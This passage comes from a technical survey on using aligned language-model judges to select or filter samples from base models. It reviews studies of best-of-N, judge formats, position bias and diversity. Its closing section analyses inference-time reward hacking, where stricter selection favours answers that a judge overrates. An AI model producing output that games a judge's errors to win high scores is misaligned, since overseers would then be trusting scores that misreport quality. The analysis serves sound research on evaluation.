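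$$G(y) = V(y)\,h_G(y), \qquad W(y) = (1 - V(y))\,h_W(y),$$

where $h_G(y)$ is the average chance of choosing $y$ when the speaker believes it correct, and $h_W(y)$ the average chance when the speaker believes it wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\frac{V(y)}{1 - V(y)} = \frac{G(y)}{W(y)} \cdot \frac{h_W(y)}{h_G(y)}.$$

If a common answer appears about equally often in both roles, the last fraction is close to 1. The odds that an answer is correct then depend on $G/W$, not on $G$ alone. Suppose a model gives helium 60% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.6% of the time when asked for something that is not a noble gas. For oganesson, the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. When asked for a noble gas, the model is 600 times as likely to give helium as oganesson, but $G/W$ is 100 for both, so a consistent judge would be 99% confident that each is correct.

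Subtracting $\ln W$ from $\ln G$ in this way raised the correlation on all three tasks, to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.48 respectively. A correction that needs less compute, subtracting the log-probability of the text without a prompt, raised it to 0.44 on instructions and 0.50 on categories but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22 on programming. Most of these results suggest that the judge's verdicts correlate more closely with correctness than with how often the model writes an answer. The judge could still have a typicality bias of the modest size found in preference data.

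#### What agreement would mean for selection

Among good answers, a correlation of 0.27 between a judge's scores and the aligned model's own probabilities accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. If the scores followed those probabilities closely, a strict selector would return the answers the model is most likely to produce, much as selection by likelihood ratios does.

Low agreement between the judge's ranking and the model's own doesn't guarantee variety, because best-of-N with a large pool keeps returning the same answer under any strict ranking. The correlation over the whole pool can also be low even when the two rankings agree closely about the few candidates at the top, which are the only ones that matter to best-of-N.

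Some methods for closing the gap between a model's judgments and its generation probabilities would make it a worse judge of base-model samples. *RankAlign* trains a model so that its "yes" scores rank answers in the same order as its generation probabilities. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, this raised the correlation between the two from 0.27 to 0.49 among good word substitutes. The training makes the model more consistent, but it also makes the model, as a judge, more strongly favor what it would have written itself.

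### Scoring, comparing and choosing from a list

The same judge can preserve variety in one judging format and reduce it in another. The formats are pointwise (scoring each candidate alone), pairwise (comparing two) and listwise (ranking or choosing from the whole pool).

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested pointwise judging on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. Picking the top score, with ties broken at random, captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over a random choice. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

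Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs in both formats. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. When the separate scores tied but the reference had a preference, the direct comparison nearly always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. The ties had therefore hidden real differences in quality. The gain was less reliable when the judge had to choose the best of four with a limited number of calls.

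Those ties can help coverage. In the five-answer example, best-of-4 returns A 28% of the time if the usable answers tie and 59% if the judge ranks A first. Switching to pairwise judging can therefore improve the average answer but narrow the output. Whether that is a good trade depends on how large the quality differences are. Landesberg's judge was right in 66% of comparisons when the reference gap was small and 94% when it was large, so an operator could use comparisons to remove clearly worse candidates and treat close decisions as ties.

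*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared all three formats on pairs of chatbot answers on which the human raters all agreed. The figures below are for GPT-4o without written reasoning.

| Judging format | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, most probable score | 80.5% |
| Pointwise, average over the score probabilities | 83.2% |
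| Pairwise, averaged over both orders | 85.9% |
| Listwise, after comparing every pair | 83.7% |
| Listwise, ranked directly | 86.8% |

Averaging over the score probabilities helps because it breaks ties. On another benchmark, GPT-4o's most probable scores on a 9-point scale tied in 17% of pairs, and the average score picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. Smaller judges often did better with pointwise scores than with comparisons. Direct ranking was the most accurate listwise method, but it was also the most affected by the order of candidates in the prompt (position bias).

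When GPT-4o, acting as the judge, explained its reasoning before giving a pointwise score, the average spread of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Its scores then reflected less uncertainty, and using the average score lost much of its advantage over using the most probable one.

Landesberg drew candidates from instruction-tuned Llama models, and Wang and colleagues drew theirs mostly from chatbots. A base-model pool would contain more fragments and unfinished answers, which a judge should reject easily in any format. Its good candidates might also differ more in style, giving a pairwise judge more reasons to prefer one over another. Neither study counted how many different acceptable answers survived, so the format's effect on coverage is a prediction from the mathematics of ties.

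#### Choosing a label

When an operator asks the judge to choose one candidate from a list, the judge samples a label, such as "candidate 7", so judging becomes sampling again. Suppose a pool contains 11 usable answers and the operator asks the judge to pick one of them at random. Over many calls, fair draws would return all 11, the same set a threshold filter would keep, but a judge whose sampling has collapsed would return the same candidate nearly every time.

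In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, and repeated each of 200 tasks 50 times. In the worst case, the most common choice accounted for 97% of calls, compared with an ideal of 25%. On English text tasks, the evenness of the choices, where 1 is perfectly even, ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's figure fell to 0.18 in Chinese. The models had to answer without reasoning, and the options were trivial, such as symbols or directions, so a judge reading real candidates might behave differently.

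A judge that has collapsed onto a label affects the output differently from one that has collapsed onto a kind of text. If the judge always picks the third candidate and the order is random, the output is a random sample from the base model, so selection neither improves quality nor reduces variety. Suppose a judge ranks A first but picks by position 30% of the time. With a pool of 16, A's share falls from 97% to 74%, while unusable text rises from almost nothing to 9%. If the software lists candidates by their base-model probability, a preference for the first position becomes a preference for common answers. Shuffling the candidates prevents this, but it can't remove a preference for a kind of text.

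Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, measured how much order matters in longer lists. Three small instruction-tuned models ranked lists of 25 films or books for a user, with each list presented in 20 orders. Two rankings of the same list put about 79 to 85% of pairs in the same order. Combining the rankings from three shuffles of a list raised this agreement to between 86 and 90%. Choosing one item at a time and reshuffling the rest raised it further, but took 25 passes instead of three.

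One correction in the same study gave every position a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five, but its rankings agreed on only 53 to 56% of pairs, barely more than chance. Checking that each position wins equally often therefore doesn't show that a judge ranks consistently.

Pointwise judging is also subject to position bias, because the judge picks a score from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged the descriptions of scores 1 to 5 in the judge's instructions. If position had no effect, each place would receive 20% of the choices. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. In the ranking test, the order of the scores changed the top candidate on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Averaging over several orders helped some judges,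 and for those, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten.

Such a bias can change a threshold filter's acceptance rate even if the stated threshold stays the same. A judge that favors the last option will be more lenient when the highest score is listed last and stricter when it is listed first. An operator can average the results over a few orderings of the score options and accept every candidate above the threshold. Ordinary code can then make any random choice among the accepted candidates, so the judge never has to choose a label at random.

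## Experiments comparing selected samples with the outputs of trained models

The most informative test of how selection affects variety would draw a pool of samples from a base model for each prompt, have an aligned model select from the pool, and compare the selected samples with the aligned model's own answers. No published experiment seems to have done all of this. The closest ones replace selection with rewriting, start from a model that is already fine-tuned, or use a proof checker as the judge.

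### The design of a direct test

Suppose an experimenter draws 1,000 candidates from a base model for each of 100 open-ended prompts, and the aligned version of that model picks 50 per prompt. The obvious comparison is with 50 answers per prompt that the aligned model writes itself. The sets must be the same size because larger sets tend to contain more distinct answers.

The experiment also needs a control, such as 50 candidates chosen at random from those that human readers accept as usable. Comparing the judge's selections with the whole pool instead would count the removal of exam exercises and unfinished sentences as a loss of variety. The control also excludes unusable text, so if the judge's selections are less varied than the control, the difference must come from the judge's preferences between usable answers.

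People would then rate the quality of all three sets, since the judge would rate its own choices highly. The experimenter would also count the different meanings in each set and record the most frequent answers.

| Variety of survivors, compared with the control | Most frequent answers among survivors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Same as the control | The judge removed only unusable text |
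| Lower | The base model's usual answers | Typicality bias |
| Lower | The aligned model's usual answers | The judge shares the aligned model's narrow preferences |
| Lower | Some other answers | The judge has a preference of its own |

The table is useful only for prompts on which the two models' most common metaphors differ. When Fortier and colleagues opened the prompt in the style of a chatbot, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all compared doubt to a shadow more often than to anything else. If the aligned model also uses shadows most often, a set of survivors full of shadows could result from either the base model's own output or the aligned model's filtering. Suitable prompts do exist, since in the Llama 3.1 family the image that dominated the base model's metaphors did not always dominate after alignment.

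A well-prompted base model with no judge would be another useful comparison, because a judge is only worth using if it improves on prompting alone. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested Llama 2 models on 50 open-ended questions, with GPT-4 rating the answers from 1 to 5. The base model scored 3.08 for helpfulness and the chat model 4.94. Adding a few worked examples to the base model's prompt raised its score to 4.34. It also raised the overlap in wording between repeated answers from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the chat model. Prompting alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the chat model's gain in helpfulness, with a little over half of its increase in repetition.

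### An aligned model that rewrites the pool

BARE is the closest published design. Zhu and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.1-70B three examples of a type of text and had it draft 500 or 1,000 more. The aligned version then rewrote each draft, with instructions to keep its concept but make it more realistic and correct. It also wrote entries from scratch, so the study has the base model's drafts, the aligned model's rewrites, and the aligned model's own samples.

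| Type of text | Average similarity, base model | Average similarity, aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Forum messages | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Predicting program output | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model's text was more varied in three of the four cases. For the forum messages, where the models also chose the topics, 500 samples from the base model covered 19 of the 20 topics, while 500 from the aligned model covered 14. Rewriting barely changed the variety of the base model's text, and for the mathematics and programming problems, the distribution of similarities was nearly the same before and after. Quality rose in all six datasets, as measured by how often GPT-4o failed to pick out the synthetic entry.

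Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on each set of mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 17.8% after training on the aligned model's problems, 22.4% with the base model's, and 29.8% with the base model's problems after the aligned model rewrote them. When the aligned model wrote both the first drafts and the revisions, the small model scored 25.4%. Rewriting hardly changed how similar those drafts were to one another either, so the extra variety in BARE came from the base model.

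In BARE, an aligned model rewrote every sample without making the set more like its own usual output, at least as measured by embeddings. This is encouraging, but the model kept one output for every draft and was instructed to preserve the idea. BARE has no selection step, which would discard most of the drafts and could lose unusual ideas with them.

### One reward model used in two ways

An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), tested selection from a fine-tuned model rather than a base model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries. They used the reward model both to select the best of 16 outputs from the fine-tuned model (best-of-16) and to train that model further with reinforcement learning from human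 feedback (RLHF). Because both methods use the same reward model, comparing them helps separate the effect of the reward model's scores from the effect of training.

On quality, GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then the fine-tuned model.

To measure diversity across prompts, Kirk and colleagues took one summary of each of 500 posts. On two metrics, one based on word sequences and one on embeddings, best-of-16 summaries were about as diverse as the fine-tuned model's or more diverse, while RLHF summaries were slightly less diverse. A third metric, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference among the three methods. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the loss of diversity across prompts under RLHF.

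The evidence on repetition within a prompt is incomplete. The RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same post were much less diverse than the fine-tuned model's on the same two metrics, but the study reports no corresponding figure for best-of-16, which would have required 256 candidates per post. Diversity across prompts is a poor substitute, since even a model that always gives the same summary for a given post can score well on it.

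Selection was also easier here than it would be from a base model, because supervised fine-tuning had already removed much of the unusable text, and probably some of the variety. The two methods may also have changed the output by different amounts. Best-of-16 cannot move the output more than 1.84 nats from the fine-tuned model, while RLHF's training objective penalizes distance from that model but does not limit it.

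Kirk and colleagues varied the penalty β. In the formula for the tilted distribution, a larger β keeps the target closer to the fine-tuned model, which was more diverse, so a model that matched its target should have become more varied as β grew. Instead, outputs for the same prompt became less diverse, and their quality fell too. This suggests that at least part of the trained models' loss of diversity came from imperfect training, which selection avoids.

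### Variety among outputs that pass a quality bar

If the base model's extra variety consists mostly of bad text, a good filter will remove it. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured what remains. They drew 32 outputs per prompt and counted variety only among those that met a standard of quality. In its simplest form, their measure is

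$$\frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs drawn}}.$$

The study used 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Each programming task specified the form of the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and similarity.

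The table compares preference-tuned models with base models from the same families. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations, and a positive number means the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Variety among outputs that meet the standard | +1.29 | +1.53 |

The base models lost their advantage at a fixed budget of 32 samples because they produced too few valid outputs for their greater variety to show.

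The number of draws doesn't have to be fixed, however, and which method does better can depend on how many are made. Suppose 10% of a base model's outputs are usable, and these are spread evenly over 100 different answers. Its aligned counterpart's outputs are usable 90% of the time but cover only 10 answers. With a perfect filter, the average numbers of different usable answers would be as follows.

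| Draws | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 105 | 10 | 10 |
| 320 | 27 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 95 | 10 |

An aligned model could look three times as varied as a base model at 32 draws, then run out of new answers and fall well behind by 320. The results of Shypula and colleagues are compatible with this reversal but don't show that it happens. The compute needed per draw also depends on the model's size. The same study found that smaller models produced more unique programs per parameter, so with the same compute an operator could draw many more samples from a small base model than from a large one.

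Variety among valid outputs would be a better measure of what a filter passes on. On that measure, Shypula and colleagues compared only fine-tuned and preference-tuned models, and only on programs. The preference-tuned models repeated themselves more, but they scored higher overall because more of their programs were valid. A filter with many draws would remove that advantage but not the repetition.

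Two details weaken the comparison with base models. The pairwise version of the measure for programs counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so a model whose valid programs were all identical could score about 0.5 if half its outputs were invalid. For stories, the result depends on ratings by GPT-4.1 mini, an aligned model. If it rates good but unusual stories too low, the result will understate the variety of the base models.

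#### What the aligned model leaves out

Lake and colleagues looked for content in the base model's answers that was missing from the aligned model's. For each of the 50 open-ended questions, they compared five answers from the base version of Llama 2 with one from the chat version. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its content. Base answers with new content tended to get low helpfulness ratings, while the helpful ones mostly repeated content from the chat answer.

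This comes close to comparing selected base-model samples with the aligned model's own samples. Keeping only the answers that GPT-4 rated helpful would mostly have left content that the chat model already provided. Lake and colleagues attribute the missing content to quality control, which probably explains much of it. But GPT-4 is also aligned, and it may give useful points low ratings because chatbots rarely make them. Five samples per question are also unlikely to include a good answer that the base model gives 1% of the time.

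Much of the overlap comes from the length of the answers. The chat model's answers averaged 552 words and the base model's 149, so one chat answer could contain several ideas that the base model spread over separate samples. On a second set of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the chat model tended to present both sides, while most of the base model's answers took one side. A long answer can make up for repetition when the user wants an overview, but not when the user wants a single job, metaphor or story.

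### Problems with checkable answers

On problems with checkable answers, researchers routinely compare models at large numbers of draws. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k.$$

Suppose a trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves another, while its starting model solves each 20% of the time. Average pass@1 is 45% for the trained model and 20% for the starting model, but average pass@16 is 50% for the trained model and 97% for the starting model.

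Kruszewski and colleagues found this pattern with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write Lean proofs and trained it further with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On 200 unseen theorems, the GRPO model did much better with one attempt per theorem, but the starting model overtook it at about 16 attempts. On one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. Models whose proof attempts used a wider range of steps and previously proved results generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

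However, selection doesn't beat every kind of training. Kruszewski and colleagues also trained models to imitate the starting model's distribution after the checker had removed incorrect proofs. The version penalized most strongly for missing parts of that distribution did better than the starting model at every number of attempts and had the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared.

Other studies of reasoning found similar results. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model being trained with reinforcement learning at first solved training questions faster than the base model, but eventually solved fewer with the same number of samples. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had not yet solved. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a pass@256 of 68.33% for a base model and 66.82% for its reinforcement-learning version. A mixture of the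 two, which used the trained model's choice of token only at selected points, reached 72.50%, though its lead over the base model is less certain than its lead over the trained model. With a single attempt, the mixture was almost as accurate as the trained model (27.16% compared with 28.32%).

These experiments support selection when the judge accepts every correct answer. They provide little evidence about an aligned judge, which may prefer some correct answers to others. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any one sample is correct, so it measures how many problems a model can solve, not how many different solutions to one problem survive selection.

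### Choosing between models word by word

In BACo, a router decides at each word whether the base model or the aligned model continues. Wang and colleagues tried several routers, including a separate language model prompted to evaluate the candidate tokens, which allows a comparison of an AI judge with much simpler rules.

Each router has a setting that shifts the balance between diversity and quality. Changing it traces a curve on a graph of diversity against quality, and Wang and colleagues' main score is the area under that curve. A high score means that the system offers good combinations of the two over a wide range of settings. They also call this score coverage, but it is different from the share of acceptable answers that survive selection. They averaged the areas over 22 graphs, one for each pairing of 11 diversity measures with two quality measures. The figures below are for the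 Llama-3-8B pair on NoveltyBench.

| System | Area score, all measures | Area score, diversity of meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Aligned model alone | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| Prompted judge as router | 0.278 | 0.254 |
| Random switching | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Best simple rule | 0.474 | 0.452 |

The best rule uses the aligned model for punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, it uses the base model whenever the base model is unsure of the next word. The prompted judge did better than either model alone but much worse than random switching, even though Wang and colleagues say they worked extensively on its prompt.

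This is weak evidence against judges as selectors. A judge that chooses each next word must do so many times per text, before the rest of the answer is written, whereas a judge of whole samples can detect that "dentist" is a complete answer, or that the text after it has turned into an English exam. The random router's high score also suggests that most of the benefit came simply from mixing the models. One of the two quality measures, perplexity under the aligned model, favors text that the aligned model would be likely to write.

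#### Equal reward scores, unequal human ratings

BACo's human evaluation is more relevant to selection because it tests the kind of score a selector would use. On NoveltyBench, a reward model gave the aligned model's outputs an average of 5.93 and BACo's 5.85, but four expert annotators who rated quality from 1 to 5 gave the aligned model an average of 2.83 and BACo 4.04. On WildChat, the annotators' averages were closer, at 3.44 for the aligned model and 3.83 for BACo. The annotators also found BACo's sets of answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on WildChat.

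A threshold filter based on this reward model would treat the two systems' outputs about equally and so would not reduce variety. Best-of-N would need the reward model to score the outputs that people preferred higher, and on average it did not. The reward model could still rank answers to a single prompt well, because equal average scores for the two systems don't show how it scores individual answers.

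The mismatch also affects how experimenters compare methods. In another test, Wang and colleagues adjusted BACo until its average reward matched that of an aligned model sampled with a method designed to increase variety. About 15% of BACo's output pairs then had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for the aligned model. Matching quality before comparing diversity is sensible, and a direct test of selection could do the same. But it would have to match the systems on human ratings, because two systems with the same reward score can differ by more than a point when people rate them on a five-point scale.

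## Experiments that vary how much is discarded

A larger pool improves best-of-N because it is more likely to contain a usable answer and gives the judge more usable answers to rank. If 10% of a base model's samples are usable, a pool of 4 contains at least one usable answer 34% of the time, and a pool of 22 does so 90% of the time. Up to about that size, a larger N mostly replaces unusable answers with usable ones. Beyond it, the extra draws mostly make the selection among usable answers stricter, which reduces coverage and may add little quality.

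The pool size at which gains stop depends on the generator. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports this for reasoning problems, with reward models as judges. Accuracy levelled off at a small number of candidates when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote them, but kept rising with the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which needed more attempts to produce a correct answer. A base model is more like the weaker generator, so it should keep benefiting from larger pools after its aligned counterpart has levelled off.

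### Discarding half of a pool of research ideas

*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the best candidates a screener loses when it discards a fixed share of a pool. The candidates were ideas for 12 scientific tasks, such as finding genes whose activity forms a spatial pattern in tissue, planning a spacecraft's route to Saturn, and predicting activity across a zebrafish's brain. For each idea, a language model searched for a research paper, named its central mechanism, and wrote a program that applied the mechanism to the task. Running the program gave the idea an objective score, called its utility. A run could take up to 40 minutes on some tasks, so a screener that removes bad programs beforehand saves a lot of computation.

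The five proposers were aligned DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, so the study doesn't test selection from a base model. Xu and colleagues withheld information about the task to get varied ideas. In one version of the gene task, the prompt asked only for a way to rank features by how much of their variation was organized across a two-dimensional lattice of samples. The model saw the full specification only when it wrote the code. Ideas became more original and less obvious when the proposers knew less about the task.

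This study counts an idea as creative if it is original, non-obvious and useful. One GPT-5.6 model estimated originality by grouping equivalent ideas, and another estimated how strongly existing knowledge suggested that an idea would work. Five researchers checked 150 pairs of ideas. They agreed with the first model on 84% of the pairs it had grouped together and 73% of the pairs it had separated, so some of the ideas it counted as different were probably the same.

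Xu and colleagues trained the screener from a base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, to rank programs using their code and the task description. They trained it on 40,733 proposals with known scores and tested it on 5,783 other proposals for the same tasks. When it discarded the lowest-ranked half, it kept 79% of the top 5% by creativity and 82% of the top 5% by utility. Random discarding would have kept 50% of each.

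Prompted judges kept fewer than the screener did. Each proposer judged its own pool by scoring programs one at a time, comparing them in pairs, naming three out of ten to discard, or ordering a list. The instructions asked only whether a program would run and score well, so taste should have played little part. But the screener had an advantage because it had learned from an average of about 3,400 scored proposals per task, so the comparison shows the value of experience with a task more clearly than it shows a fault in aligned judges. An operator who filters metaphors can't score them by running them and so has no comparable training data, which makes a prompted judge the more realistic option.

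#### How the trade-off might continue

A simple model shows what could happen at other discard ratios. If the screener's scores and the true utilities both follow a bell curve, keeping 82% of the top 5% after discarding half implies a correlation of about 0.41 between them. The table applies that correlation to other ratios, so all its figures except the measured 82% are calculated.

| Share discarded | Share of the top 5% kept | Share of survivors that belong to the top 5% |
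|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5% |
| 25% | 95% | 6% |
| 50% | 82% | 8% |
| 75% | 57% | 11% |
| 90% | 31% | 16% |
| 95% | 19% | 19% |

Discarding the first quarter of proposals loses almost none of the excellent ones. Raising the discarded share from 50% to 95% more than doubles the share of excellent proposals among those kept, but at 95% the screener discards four fifths of all the excellent proposals in the pool. That could still be worthwhile if new proposals take little time or money to produce and tests take a lot.

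Xu and colleagues argue that screening out weak candidates is easier than finding the best one. They assume that a judge orders two candidates correctly more often when their utilities are further apart. Under that assumption, screening is easier if the gap between the worst candidate kept and the best one discarded is larger than the gap between the top two. That condition will often fail. When half of a pool of 100 with normally distributed utilities is discarded, the 50th and 51st candidates are on average about 0.025 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.36 for the top two.

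Screening is still safer, but for a different reason. Mistakes near the cutoff matter little because they only swap one middling proposal for another. To lose a top-5% proposal, which is at least 1.6 standard deviations above average, the screener has to place it in the bottom half.

#### Top proposals and different ideas

Keeping most of the top proposals doesn't guarantee keeping most of the different ideas. The missing 18% could be spread evenly across mechanisms, or could include every proposal based on one unusual mechanism. The similar figures for creativity and utility are mildly reassuring, since a screener strongly biased against original ideas should have lost many more of the creative proposals. But the creativity measure includes utility, and training a screener on scores doesn't teach it to keep an original idea whose first program performs poorly.

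Xu and colleagues also added their method to SimpleTES, an existing system that proposes programs, tests them and builds on the results. With both restricted information and the screener, the search finished with higher scores on all five tasks and needed fewer tests to match the original system. The best score rose from 0.906 to 0.918 on the gene task and from 0.629 to 0.679 on anomaly detection. When they added the two parts separately on the gene task, restricted information mainly raised the final score by making the proposals more varied, while the screener mainly made the search faster by discarding some of them.

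### Raising N with a language-model judge

Best-of-N discards three of four candidates at N = 4 and 39 of 40 at N = 40. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this range on 200 science and 200 medical questions. Two small aligned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the answers. Either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the system kept the highest-scoring one.

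A separate, larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers on a 100-point scale. Their mean gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and N. The average candidate was about as good as a single answer at every N, so the improvement came from selection.

However, the judges had unusually good guidance. Both they and the grader saw a rubric for each question, a weighted list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't do. A judge asked to pick the best story has no such list. The grader was also a language model, so part of the gain could come from errors it shared with the judges.

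Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of a larger N but not its effect on diversity. In the five-answer example, best-of-40 returns A 99.99% of the time. Long medical answers can differ in wording and emphasis and still satisfy a rubric, so selecting among them may reduce diversity less. Ten times as many answers gave only 2.2 times the improvement, while the KL bound rose from 0.64 to 2.71 nats, so the gain per nat fell by about half.

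In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the pool but always discarded three quarters of it. They used beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the system continues only the most promising ones. The system kept one of four, two of eight or five of 20. The larger pools gave better final answers in every setting.

Even so, selection sometimes lowered scores. With Llama answering the science questions and GPT-OSS-20B as judge, selection scored 40.5, 45.4 and 51.0 at the three pool sizes, compared with 55.1 for a single answer without selection. This was probably because the judge couldn't tell from a fragment how the whole answer would turn out. Judging candidates only once they are complete avoids that problem.

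### Good average agreement and poor choices

In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 agreed much better with the reference scores overall (a correlation of 0.47) than within prompts (0.27). It picked the best of four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

To see where the overall agreement comes from, split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is then

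$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

With $r_{\text{within}} = 0.27$, the second term is only 0.06. The remaining 0.41 comes from differences between prompts.

Ties made the problem worse. On about 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, picking one at random yields an average quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because a rescaling that preserves their order leaves the same answers tied at the top.

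Asking for more judgments helped only a little. Having the judge score each answer five times and averaging the scores cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, but raised the accuracy of the choice only from 48.4% to 51.4% in that 500-prompt test. Comparing every pair of answers could work worse than scoring each answer separately. When GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers on 100 prompts, full pairwise comparison achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 26.2% for separate scores.

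#### The same judge as a filter

Landesberg's data also contained one deliberately bad answer per prompt. When GPT-5 gave different scores to an ordinary answer and a bad one, it ranked them correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for two ordinary answers. This is good evidence for a lenient filter, because the judge was much more reliable at identifying bad answers than at ranking ordinary ones.

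The result also shows that bad answers in a test set can make a judge look better than it is. Including them raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of possible improvement captured from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among ordinary answers. A base model's pool contains many fragments and failed attempts, so a judge could score very well on the whole pool and still rank the usable candidates poorly. An operator who plans to use best-of-N should test the judge on usable candidates alone.

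Most of Landesberg's results compare answers from different models or different system prompts. In a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-N, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four samples from a single Llama model. It captured 2.2% of the possible improvement, despite an overall correlation of 0.70 with a stronger judge. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable. Samples from a base model would probably differ more in quality, which should make the choice easier.

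A longer list of alternatives makes selection harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found them less accurate at picking a verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring it against one. Some drop is expected, because the verified answer loses if the judge overrates any one of the alternatives.

### When the score rises and quality falls

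An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it. As the number of samples N grows, the top-scoring answer becomes more likely to be an overrated one. At some point, true quality can fall while the judge's score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) analyzes this form of over-optimization.

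Let $u$ be an answer's percentile in the judge's ranking of everything the generator might write, from 0 to 1, and let $t(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. If no two answers tie, the winner's expected true quality is

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 t(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight near $u = 1$ as N grows, so the outcome increasingly depends on the quality of the answers the judge scores highest. Suppose true quality equals the percentile up to 0.95, but the top 5% consists of answers with zero quality that the judge overrates. Then $f(N) = \frac{N}{N+1}\,0.95^{N+1}$.

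| Rule | Average percentile by the judge | Average true quality | Share of worthless answers that fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 0.45 | 5% |
| Best-of-4 | 80% | 0.62 | 19% |
| Best-of-16 | 94% | 0.39 | 56% |
| Best-of-40 | 98% | 0.12 | 87% |
| Filter that discards half | 75% | 0.65 | 10% |
| Filter that discards 90% | 95% | 0.46 | 50% |

Best-of-N reaches its highest true quality at N = 4. A filter that discards half the samples does better than best-of-N at any N, because it can at most double the share of worthless answers. Filtering works best in this example when it discards about 69% of samples, but a filter that discards 95% keeps only worthless answers.

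Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N, true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An operator who has reliably measured a rise followed by a fall can therefore stop increasing N, because quality will not rise again.

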